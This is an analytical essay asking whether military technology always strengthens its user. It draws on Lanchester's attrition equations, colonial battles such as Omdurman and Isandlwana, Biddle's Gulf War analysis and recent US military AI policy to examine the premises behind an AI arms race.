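# Does military technology always increase its user's power? What the answer means for arms races and the control of AI

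## The claim and the argument built on it

Military technology is the equipment and software that armed forces use to find, attack and protect things, including weapons, vehicles, radios, radars, satellites and computer programs. Governments pay for it because they expect it to make them stronger. The amplification claim generalizes this expectation to say that military technology increases the power of whoever uses it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the claim more important because some governments now assume in their planning that the state with the most capable systems will prevail over the others. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) quotes Vladimir Putin expressing this view in 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

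In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the drones and robots of all the American services. He named the project to build it after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat the French. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, adds that France won the war around 1453, which Hegseth left out. The longbow can therefore be used to support the amplification claim or to question it, depending on whether one looks at the battle or the whole war.

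### What military AI is

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Navy's instructions apply the new name to everything the old definition covered, according to Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system well beyond human ability, but the Pentagon's usage also includes software that sorts drone video.

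Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can be used in many weapons and many other things. He also distinguishes three degrees of machine independence. An automatic device, such as an explosive on a tripwire, reacts mechanically to a trigger. An automated system works through several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system pursues a goal and can choose how to reach it within limits its makers set.

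Most of the argument about military AI concerns decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. An American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began as a way to analyse drone footage. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. US policy does not forbid new autonomous weapons but requires extra technical and procedural review, as Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Good Morning America (2026). An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. In cyber operations, an agent might search a network for weaknesses and then exploit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists cyber operations, intelligence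 analysis and operational planning among American security agencies' uses for Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which covers an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress.

### Who relies on the claim

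The plainest official statement is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. In it Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and calls the change a race in which "speed wins". One of the memo's seven "pace-setting projects" will build AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what people meant it to do.

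Hegseth never argues in the memo that winning this race will make the winner more powerful. He assumes it will and writes about how to win. Other officials make the same assumption. U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* says the Air Force's April 2026 strategies treat data and AI as "decisive force multipliers". Perez's *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, declared in December 2025 that "there is no prize for second place". Hegseth makes one concession, that American data is "meaningless" as an advantage if the department's developers and operators cannot exploit it.

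In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) gives an argument for the claim. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary film-maker, writes that "all else being equal, AI strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals", and he calls the view that cheap drones favour small countries "flatly wrong". He expects enormous fleets controlled by AI models in large data centres to dominate drone warfare, much as a few giant firms replaced the many small ones of the early internet. He argues that no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. AI, he says, already beats people at navigating terrain, identifying targets and evading defences, and it reacts fast enough to meet an attack by thousands of drones. He adds that chips are now so cheap that every drone can carry its own AI, which makes it less dependent on radio links that an enemy can jam, and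 that weapons without crews can be smaller, faster and disposable, so a state can make a great many.

Ferguson expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI models and computing, training data, and, perhaps most importantly, the political and organisational ability to deploy all of it over the resistance of established interests. He holds that the United States, with the world's leading AI industry, "lost a war it should have won" against Iran in 2026 because it had built its forces around older weapons. His essay therefore supports only the claim that AI favours large states that manage to reorganise themselves around it, which is narrower than his slogan. Ferguson discloses stakes in six AI venture funds, in Nvidia and Microsoft, and in many AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the industry whose importance he is judging.

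Opponents of military AI often accept much of the claim too. In *AI warfare and power*, Marriage criticizes rich states for refining automated targeting on people in poorer ones, and concludes that the hierarchies of power remain, "occasional reversals notwithstanding". Like Ferguson, she thinks the technology strengthens the already strong, but she objects to who controls it and who suffers from it.

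### Toyama's law of amplification

A more careful version of the claim came from the study of computer projects in poor countries, most of which disappointed their sponsors. To explain why, Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies people's existing capacity "in the direction of human intent" but cannot supply capacity or intent where they are missing. He later named this theory the law of amplification.

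The argument depends heavily on the word "multiplies". Suppose one organisation starts with a capacity of 10 and another with 2. If a new tool adds 5 to each, they end at 15 and 7, and the weaker one has caught up in relative terms. If the tool triples each one's capacity, they end at 30 and 6, so the ratio is still five to one and the gap has grown from 8 to 24. An organisation that starts at zero gains nothing from a tool that multiplies capacity.

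Toyama finds three mechanisms behind this. Richer people get more of the technology, they are better able to use it, and they more often want to use it in ways that improve their position. To isolate the second mechanism, he imagines giving a university researcher and a poor farmer each a connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. Because the computers are the same, the researcher must raise more because of education and contacts. His main field evidence comes from telecentres, which are internet kiosks for poor villages. Enthusiasts wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Most telecentres could not cover their running costs, and the few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them. By 2023 he was also applying the law to AI. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama: AI amplifies the good and the bad in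 society* (2023), he says face recognition helps responsible police departments catch suspects and leads sloppy officials to arrest innocent people.

The law implies that buying the best system does little for an army that lacks the skill to use it. But it applies less well to battlefields than to villages, because a telecentre has no enemy who studies it and adapts. Toyama himself describes the research on telecentres as limited in rigour and scale. Some of his evidence also fits a multiplier badly. He cites Mark Warschauer's finding that computers had no effect or a negative one in struggling schools, but a multiplier greater than one would increase any positive capacity, however small. Finally, the phrase "in the direction of human intent" assumes that the tool does what its users intend and that they share one intent.

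### Three meanings of power

People who say that technology brings power may mean any of three things. Capability is what an armed force can find, destroy or protect. Success in war is what the force achieves against an enemy who fights back, such as winning a battle or holding a city. A political result is what a state gets its opponent to give up by fighting or threatening, such as a province or a weapons programme. The longbow raised English capability and helped to win a battle, but France gained the lasting political result.

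Hegseth's memo is almost entirely about capability. He wants AI to "compound the lethality of our military", and he orders his officials to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact". None of these measures shows what an opponent concedes. Ferguson similarly writes that with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day in the war with Iran, the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets and "possibly" kept the Strait of Hormuz open, but he does not say what Iran would then have agreed to.

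Power can also be absolute or relative. Suppose two rival states can each strike 100 targets a day, and both adopt a new targeting system that lets them strike 200. Each has doubled its absolute capability but gained nothing relative to the other, and each now faces twice the destruction if war comes. If only one had adopted the system, it would have led by 200 to 100 until its rival caught up.

Horowitz gives the machine gun as a historical case of the same pattern. It helped the attacker when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, the gun combined with barbed wire to help produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. The armies on both sides could kill far more men than earlier armies could, but for years neither side could use that to win.

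### The five premises

The step from "AI makes armed forces more capable" to "a state should want the most capable AI first" is longer than it looks. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Better technology raises a force's capability.
2. Greater capability brings political results.
3. The advantage stays with its holder long enough to matter.
4. The technology does what its user intends.
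5. The user is a single party whose gain is the state's gain.

The conclusion is that a state gains by having the most capable AI first. The case for racing rests largely on it.

Ferguson's essay mostly defends the premise about capability, and his most concrete reasons are for that premise. Neither he nor Hegseth offers much on political results.

Horowitz argues that whether an advantage lasts depends on where the useful technology comes from. If commercial firms drive progress and military systems stay close to civilian ones, AI will spread quickly and early adopters will keep little of their lead. They will keep more of it if the uses that count come out of military research or need computing power that only the richest can afford. Hegseth's statements give support to both possibilities. He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but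 public release also makes those models available to other buyers. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the speech announcing the new command, he credited cheap computing and commercial manufacturing with the spread of low-cost precision weapons. For a lasting lead, he relies on assets that are harder to copy, above all computing, private capital and operational data from two decades of combat. Ferguson agrees about the data and notes that China has not fought a war since 1979.

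On obedience, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment in effect admits that the systems may not do quite what their users intend, but he judges that delay would be worse. He doesn't estimate how bad either would be. On whether there is a single user, the memo requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a clause that would be pointless if the Pentagon and the companies always wanted the same thing. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute in which Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different limits on Claude.

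An argument that needs all five premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, since real premises are not independent. A state could also gain from leading in AI for a reason outside this argument, such as growth in its civilian economy. Still, finding each premise fairly plausible is not enough to make the conclusion plausible.

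### What "always" adds

The universal form of the amplification claim is that military technology always increases its user's power, regardless of the user, the enemy or what the war is about. One clear counterexample refutes this, but not the weaker claim that technology usually increases its user's power, or does so under certain conditions. Careful writers defend only the weaker claim. Toyama says that technology "tends to" amplify existing inequalities, and Ferguson includes the qualifier "all else being equal".

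A counterexample to the premise about capability must also show that a technology left its user less able to fight than the same user would have been without it. This could happen if soldiers trusted a faulty machine or the enemy learned to exploit the technology. A well-equipped state's defeat is not enough, since the state might have lost sooner with worse equipment. England's defeat in 1453 shows that a superior weapon need not bring a lasting political result, but it does not show that the longbow made England weaker.

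Claims about tendencies are harder to refute but also harder to establish, because they need evidence on how often the effect occurs, how large it is and what it depends on. The qualifier "all else being equal" makes them harder still to test. Ferguson counts organisational ability among the sources of power, so he can blame poor organisation whenever a technologically advanced state fails. He may be right each time, but unless someone measures the organisation before the war, no outcome could count against his claim. Toyama's "capacity" can be misused in the same way.

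What usually happens can also differ from what happens on average. A reply to Toyama, Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, points out that more projects fail than succeed even in Silicon Valley, and argues that the hits are what matter. Similarly, a type of military technology might disappoint most of the armed forces that buy it and still raise their power on average, if the few successes are large enough. A long list of failed programmes would therefore not refute the claim about averages, and a single victory, even one as complete as Agincourt, is not evidence of what usually happens.

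## How better weapons multiply force in battle

The mathematical argument that better technology makes a force more capable is more than a century old. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the English engineer Lanchester (1916) asked how much an army's strength depends on its numbers and how much on its weapons. Osipov (1915) worked independently on a similar question in Russia, in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*.

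Lanchester began by contrasting ancient and modern fighting. In a line of swordsmen, each man fights roughly one opponent, so if a general brings twice as many soldiers, the extra ones wait behind the front. With rifles, everyone in the larger army can shoot at once, so each man in the smaller army comes under more fire than he can return.

### Two laws of attrition

Call the two armies' numbers A and B, and let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning how many enemies one soldier puts out of action in a unit of time. If every soldier can aim at an enemy, each army shrinks at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

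dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides equal to −abAB. The left-hand sides are then equal, so aA·dA/dt − bB·dB/dt = 0, and aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Army B reaches zero first if this quantity is positive, and army A does if it is negative. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Lanchester called this the n-square law. Numbers are squared because a larger army both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more men.

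Splitting an army weakens it for the same reason. Lanchester calculates that an army of 1,000 men can destroy two groups of 500 equally good opponents, one after the other, and lose only 293 men. If the 1,000 opponents fought together, the two armies would be evenly matched.

Gunners often fire at an area where they know the enemy is, without aiming at anyone in particular. A shell then hits more men if there are more men in the area, so an army's losses rise with its own numbers as well as with the enemy's:

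dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Here a and b stand for effectiveness per enemy soldier in the target area. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes the right-hand sides equal again, but the quantity that stays constant is now aA − bB. Fighting strength under unaimed fire is therefore effectiveness times numbers, rather than effectiveness times the square of numbers. Lanchester thought that hand-to-hand fighting also came close to this linear law. MacKay (2005) adds in *Lanchester combat models* that an army can make unaimed fire less effective by spreading out, because each shell then lands among fewer men.

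### What a fourfold advantage is worth

Suppose 1,000 soldiers are each four times as effective as an opponent. Under aimed fire, their strength is 4 × 1,000² = 4,000,000, so 2,000 opponents can match them, since 2,000² is also 4,000,000. Under unaimed fire, 4,000 opponents are needed to match them.

If the 1,000 face 1,500 opponents under aimed fire, the difference in strength is 4,000,000 − 1,500² = 1,750,000. When the last opponent falls, 4A² still equals 1,750,000, so about 661 of the 1,000 are left. With equal weapons, the 1,000 would lose and about 1,118 of their opponents would remain (√(1,500² − 1,000²)).

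Better weapons have an even larger effect on the exchange ratio, the number of opponents put out of action for each soldier lost. With equal weapons, the army of 1,000 puts about 382 opponents out of action before losing all its own soldiers, or 0.38 for each soldier lost. With the better weapons, it puts all 1,500 out of action and loses 339, or about 4.4 for each soldier lost. Making each soldier four times as effective improves the exchange ratio more than elevenfold and turns a defeat into a victory. This is the best theoretical argument for the premise. A moderate advantage in weapons can decide a battle, and the advantage grows as the battle continues because more of the army's soldiers survive to keep shooting.

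The square law also limits how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. Lanchester supposes that one man with a machine gun does as much damage as 16 riflemen. Under aimed fire, it would take 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so that dividing 1,000 by 16 suggests. The enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of only four men. The same arithmetic applies to the huge drone fleets that Ferguson expects. Under aimed fire, doubling the number of drones adds as much strength as making each drone four times as effective, so a state would often gain more from software that lets it operate many more drones than from software that improves each one.

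### What the equations leave out

Lanchester knew that his equations left out a great deal. He wrote that training, morale and many other factors could not be put into an equation, any more than the quality of wine could be judged by its weight. The equations also have no terms for supply, surprise, reserves or retreat, and real armies usually stop fighting long before they are wiped out.

An opponent can also try to change the conditions of the battle. Lanchester imagines 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, against 1,200 men with ordinary rifles. At long range, with both sides firing at areas, the gunners' strength is 1,600 against 1,200, so they should win. If the riflemen rush close enough to pick out individual gunners, the square law applies, and they win even if half of them die on the way, since 600² is 360,000 and 16 × 100² is 160,000. MacKay describes an opposite case, in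 which a few very well-armed soldiers face an enormous crowd. The soldiers find targets everywhere, while most of the crowd cannot bring its weapons to bear. The linear law then applies, at least in the early stages, even though everyone is aiming, and the better-armed side does much better than the square law would suggest.

A more basic limitation is that Lanchester assumed that military technology always increases its user's power, which is the claim in question. In both laws, raising a side's effectiveness always helps it. Neither can represent a weapon that gives away its user's position, or one that soldiers trust when they should not. The equations can be used to calculate how much a real improvement in effectiveness is worth, but not to establish that a new technology is an improvement.

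### How well the laws fit real battles

In the first well-known test, *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) applied the square law for aimed fire, with an extra term for reinforcements, to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 and judged it valid for that battle. But *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis of Iwo Jima in which rival laws also fit closely. The square law had an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), the linear law had 0.90, and a logarithmic law, under which an army's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, had 0.94. Because all three laws fit closely, a close fit is only weak evidence for any one of them.

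Lanchester's laws have mostly fitted other campaigns poorly. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that losses in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a single, constant version of the square law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, concluded that neither the square nor the linear law fitted the German offensive of 1944 and the Allied response. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests on land battles and says that none established the square law. Lanchester expected the law to fit better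 at sea and in the air, but he also used land armies as examples, so Lawrence goes too far in saying that Lanchester did not think it should apply on land. The square law has also failed in the air, where Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several campaigns and found instead a persistent difference between attacking and defending.

The Lanchester equations did better in a study of Korean War battles whose simulated units had to follow the tactics of the real ones. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports that they predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 per cent. The equations may therefore work for short periods of continuous fighting and fail for long campaigns, in which units spend much of their time waiting, moving or resting. MacKay suspects that this is partly a problem of evidence, because nobody keeps good records during the steady slaughter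 that the equations describe.

How much better technology helps depends heavily on which law applies. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles in which the best-fitting exponent on troop numbers is about 0.7, compared with 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. A force of 1,000 soldiers who are four times as effective as their opponents would match 2,000 of them under the square law, 4,000 under the linear law and about 7,200 with an exponent of 0.7. The historical data do not settle which figure is right, and MacKay warns that the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that they are of little use for prediction.

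It is also unclear how much of the effectiveness in these studies comes from weapons, because analysts usually infer it from losses, which also depend on leadership, terrain, surprise and luck. The colonial wars of the late nineteenth century help separate these influences, because armies with similar weapons fought similar opponents in very different ways.

### Omdurman, Isandlwana and Adwa

| Battle | European-led army | Its dead | Opponents | Their dead | Opponents killed per death in the European-led army |
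|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | about 1,800 | over 1,300 | 10,000–15,000 engaged | 1,000–3,000 | about 1 to 2 |
| Rorke's Drift, 1879 | about 150 | 17 | 3,000–4,000 | at least 351 | at least 20 |
| Abu Klea, 1885 | 1,400 | 74 | about 3,000 engaged | 1,100 | 15 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 14,500–17,800 | about 6,000 | 73,000–100,000 | 3,900–7,000 | about 1 |
| Atbara, 1898 | 14,000 | 83 | about 15,000 | over 2,000 | 24 |
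| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 48 | 35,000–50,000 | 12,000 | 250 |

The Battle of Omdurman is the most famous example of what superior weapons can do. On 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers met the army of the Mahdist State, an Islamic state that had driven Egypt out of most of Sudan. Kitchener had magazine rifles, Maxim machine guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. Most of the Mahdists had spears and swords, and their firearms were older. They charged across open ground, and about 12,000 of them were killed and 13,000 wounded, compared with 48 killed and 382 wounded on Kitchener's side.

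Lanchester's equations reproduce those losses only if each of Kitchener's soldiers was roughly 50 to 85 times as effective as a Mahdist, depending on which of the laws is used and on the estimate of Mahdist numbers. But that figure reflects more than the weapons. Five months earlier, at the Atbara River, Kitchener had fought another Mahdist army with much the same equipment, but there the Mahdists stayed inside a fortified camp and he had to storm it. He still won easily, but about 24 Mahdists died for each of his own dead, rather than 250. Much of the difference must come from the way the Mahdists fought. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued similarly that the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War depended on Iraqi mistakes as well as American technology.

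At Isandlwana, the side with better weapons lost. On 22 January 1879 a Zulu army overran a British camp in Zululand and killed more than 1,300 of about 1,800 defenders. The British had two field guns, and their infantry carried the Martini–Henry, a breech-loading rifle that could fire 12 rounds a minute. The Zulus relied mainly on spears, with some older firearms. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had not fortified the camp and had marched off that morning with a large part of his force. By the square law, each remaining defender would have needed to be roughly 30 to 70 times as effective as a Zulu for the British to win. This estimate is rough, since most of the Zulus had to come close to kill, but it shows how numbers can overwhelm much better weapons.

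Later the same day part of the Zulu army attacked the British post at Rorke's Drift, where about 150 men had built walls out of grain bags and biscuit boxes. The defenders had the same rifle as the troops at Isandlwana and faced far worse odds, more than 20 to one, but they held out and lost 17 men. The walls limited how many Zulus could reach the defenders at once, much as the front line did in Lanchester's ancient battles, so the attackers could not make full use of their numbers.

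The British soldiers at Isandlwana would almost certainly have lost faster with spears, so their defeat doesn't refute the premise about capability. It would count against the premise only if Chelmsford left the camp unfortified because he trusted his rifles, and would have fortified it if they had been worse. That is possible, but it requires a judgment about what he would have done.

At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, the technological gap was much smaller. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years acquiring modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including some from Italy while the two countries were on good terms. His army outnumbered the Italian one by at least four to one. The Italian brigades also lost contact with each other during a night march, so the Ethiopians could fight them separately. Given similar weapons, superior numbers and a divided enemy, the square law predicts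 an Ethiopian victory.

Rifles alone were not enough for Ethiopian forces to win, however. A year before Adwa, at Coatit, about 3,900 Italian-led troops had beaten an army from the Ethiopian province of Tigray that had 12,000 men with rifles and another 7,000 with swords and spears. When Italy invaded again in the 1930s, the gap in weapons had reopened. At Amba Aradam, in February 1936, 70,000 Italians had 280 field guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft, while 80,000 Ethiopians had 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. Italy suffered about 800 casualties and Ethiopia about 18,000. The contrast with Adwa supports the premise that better weapons multiply force, but weapons may not explain all of the difference, because by 1936 Italy had also nearly caught up in numbers.

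### Where European weapons did not suffice

The historian Headrick, in *Power Over Peoples*, traces the relationship between technology and Western empire from the Portuguese voyages of the 1430s to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Sailing ships gave the Portuguese an advantage in the Indian Ocean for a century but could not defeat Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The weapons and methods Spain used to conquer Mexico and Peru did not work in Chile or Africa.

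Headrick gives two general reasons for such failures. A technology may work only in a particular environment, or the people under attack may respond in a way the attacker didn't expect. Sailing ships that could defeat any other vessel on the open ocean were less useful in narrow waters with unreliable winds, where galleys could row. In tropical Africa, disease killed European soldiers and their horses. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and became formidable cavalry.

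Headrick also thinks that superior technology brings power over nature more reliably than power over other people. Kitchener's campaign fits this well. He could use his Maxims at Omdurman only because river steamers and a railway across the desert had carried his army and its ammunition deep into Sudan.

These cases limit the claim that better weapons multiply force. Lanchester's equations treat an army's effectiveness as constant, but in Headrick's history it depends on the place and on what the opponent does. A ship or a gun can be worth several enemies in one setting and very little in another. It can still be true that better weapons usually help in the conditions they suit, but a state cannot assume they will be as valuable in the next war as they were in the last.

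### The battles people remember

Famous battles are a poor sample for judging how much better weapons help. People remember Omdurman because the result was so one-sided, and Isandlwana because the better-armed side lost. Few remember Om Waragat, in Darfur, where Mahdist insurgents badly mauled an Egyptian government force in 1882. Estimates of the losers' dead also usually come from the winners.

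Decisions made before the fighting also affect which battles take place. A weaker side that understands the enemy's weapons will often avoid open battle, so the battles that do occur include many in which somebody misjudged the odds. Lists of battles leave out opponents who hid, dispersed or waited, which makes the advantage of superior weapons look larger than it is over a whole war. They also leave out opponents who surrendered without fighting, which makes the advantage look smaller. Counting well-known battles therefore can't show how often better weapons win.

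The size of the distortion is easier to judge within a single conflict. At Tamai, in 1884, British troops killed about 18 Mahdists for each of their own dead. The ratio was 15 to 1 at Abu Klea, 24 to 1 at the Atbara and 250 to 1 at Omdurman. A reader who knew only Omdurman would therefore overestimate the usual ratio in these British-led victories at least tenfold. But even the less famous battles were extremely one-sided, which is hard to explain without a large contribution from weapons. So the colonial record supports the premise as a strong tendency in open battle, with exceptions when the better-armed side was badly deployed or hugely outnumbered.

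Better weapons multiply force in battle, but a state can win its battles and still fail to get what it fought for. Since 1800, strong states have won a shrinking share of their wars against weak opponents. The British column at Abu Klea was marching to rescue General Charles Gordon, whom the Mahdists had besieged in Khartoum. It won the battle, killing about 15 Mahdists for each of its own dead, but reached the city two days after the Mahdists had taken it and killed Gordon.

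## Why the same technology gives some armed forces more than others

Kitchener's results at the Atbara and at Omdurman differed largely because the Mahdists fought differently in the two battles. In *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle (2004) builds a general theory around such differences. He argues that battles depend heavily on force employment, which means the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an armed force uses its troops and weapons. The same new technology can therefore have opposite effects on two armies that fight differently.

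Most theories that rival Biddle's compare what armies own. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) summarizes the ones he argues against. Some scholars count troops and resources. Others ask whether the technology of a period favours attack or defence, and say that the machine gun favoured defenders until the tank helped attackers. A third group compares the two sides' technology directly, much as Lanchester compared machine-gunners with riflemen.

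### Lethality and exposure

In *Military Power*, Biddle starts from the premise that by 1914 firepower had already made it suicidal for massed troops to cross open ground, and that later technology has only increased the range at which exposure can be fatal.

But a weapon can kill only the soldiers it can reach. During the First World War, armies learned to advance in small, scattered groups that moved from cover to cover while artillery and machine guns forced the enemy to keep down. They combined infantry, artillery and later tanks so that each made up for the others' weaknesses. Defenders hid their positions, spread them over a deep area and kept reserves behind them. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. The system is hard to learn because scattered groups need junior leaders who can act without waiting for orders, and many armies have never mastered it.

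These skills matter more as weapons improve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a poorly trained army has 80 per cent of its troops exposed, a well-trained army has 5 per cent exposed, and the enemy hits 10 per cent of exposed troops. If a new weapon raises that hit rate to 50 per cent, the poorly trained army's losses rise from 8 to 40 per cent of its troops, while the well-trained army's rise from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

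| Army (invented numbers) | Losses to the old weapon | Losses to the new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained, 80% exposed | 8% | 40% |
| Well trained, 5% exposed | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Both armies lose five times as many troops as before, which is another 32 per cent of the poorly trained army but only another 2 per cent of the well-trained one. Technology multiplies a weakness here, rather than people's strengths as in Toyama's law.

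If these two armies started with equal numbers, had the same weapons and inflicted these losses on each other, the new weapon would favour the well-trained army even though both sides had it. Under Lanchester's square law, the well-trained army would then be about 1.2 times as strong as the other with the old weapon (0.995² ÷ 0.92²) and about 2.6 times as strong with the new one (0.975² ÷ 0.6²).

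Biddle thinks something similar has happened since 1900. The gap between armies that can use the modern system and those that cannot has grown, while battles between armies that both use it have changed surprisingly little. Superior numbers also matter less than people expect, because an exposed army may not survive long enough to use them.

Biddle also expresses the theory as a formal model in which numbers, weapons and force employment interact, so an analyst has to know how both sides fight to work out what a weapon is worth. Kugler (2005), reviewing *Military Power*, takes the theory to mean that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology, so weapons still matter. The theory is also easier to test than Ferguson's appeal to organisational ability, because an observer can record how deep a defence is, or how many troops are in reserve, before anyone knows who won.

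### The 1991 Gulf War

In early 1991 a Coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) tried to explain why the Coalition lost so few soldiers. Of its 795,000 troops, 240 died in the attack, fewer than one in 3,000. This was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967. Every published forecast of Coalition losses had been too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten.

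Many analysts credited Coalition technology, especially the six weeks of bombing before the ground attack. Biddle replies that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks. At least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles were in units known to have fought back.

Advanced American tanks do not explain the low losses either. The Marines mostly had tanks of a 1960s design, without the heat-detecting sights or special armour of the Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. But the Marines had the same advanced air support, so the comparison shows only that the newest tanks were not essential. It does not show that the Coalition could have done without advanced technology.

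Other analysts said that the Iraqis didn't fight. That was largely true of the conscripts at the border, but not of the Republican Guard. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American crews heard bullets hitting their vehicles. Some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind. After dark the Iraqis counter-attacked. They still lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed only one American vehicle and killed one soldier. One American unit of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes.

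Biddle's own explanation is that Iraqi mistakes let American weapons work as well as they did on a test range. The Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles marked the tanks' positions and did little to stop a shell. Its outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Earlier armies had been just as unskilled, but their opponents lacked the weapons to exploit their mistakes as fully.

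Biddle tested this with a detailed computer reconstruction of 73 Easting, which let him rerun the battle with one factor changed. When he gave the Americans less advanced weapons and kept the Iraqi mistakes, American losses were about ten times as high as in the real battle. He also concluded that if the Iraqis had made no mistakes, Coalition casualties in the war would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts.

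Biddle acknowledges that his simulation's results depend on its assumptions. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) explains that the program gave all troops American levels of skill unless he added errors, so his simulated Iraqis without errors were extremely skilled. He argues that partial improvement would have helped the Iraqis little, because only very skilled defenders can offset modern weapons. This favors a state with superior technology, since few of its opponents are likely to be that skilled.

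### Whether technology alone would have won

The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own. As evidence that skill was sufficient, he cited the fighting at Burqan, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. For technology, he pointed to Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at American M1s from close range and did little damage.

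Biddle replies that Burqan was an easier task than most of the Coalition's fighting, since the Marines were defending against a half-hearted attack rather than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, the Iraqis had at least 76 tanks of their best type but scored only between 4 and 11 hits. They still destroyed four M1s, so the M1 was not invulnerable. Biddle thinks that better gunners who aimed for the thin side and rear armour would have destroyed many more.

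Biddle's answer is convincing on why losses were so low, but less so on whether the Coalition would have won with only one of its advantages. He accepts that superior skill alone gave Israel a one-sided victory in 1967, and says that the Coalition's victory in 1991 surprised nobody. Press may therefore be right that the Coalition would still have won, though probably with many more dead.

The debate over the wider theory continued in 2005, when the military historian Eliot Cohen reviewed the book in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and Biddle replied in the same issue (*Military Power: A Reply*, 2005). *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied the formal model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008. The model's results did not match what happened, which suggests that analysts should also consider morale and unit cohesion. One short war is not much evidence against the theory,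 but armies can collapse for reasons that have little to do with tactics.

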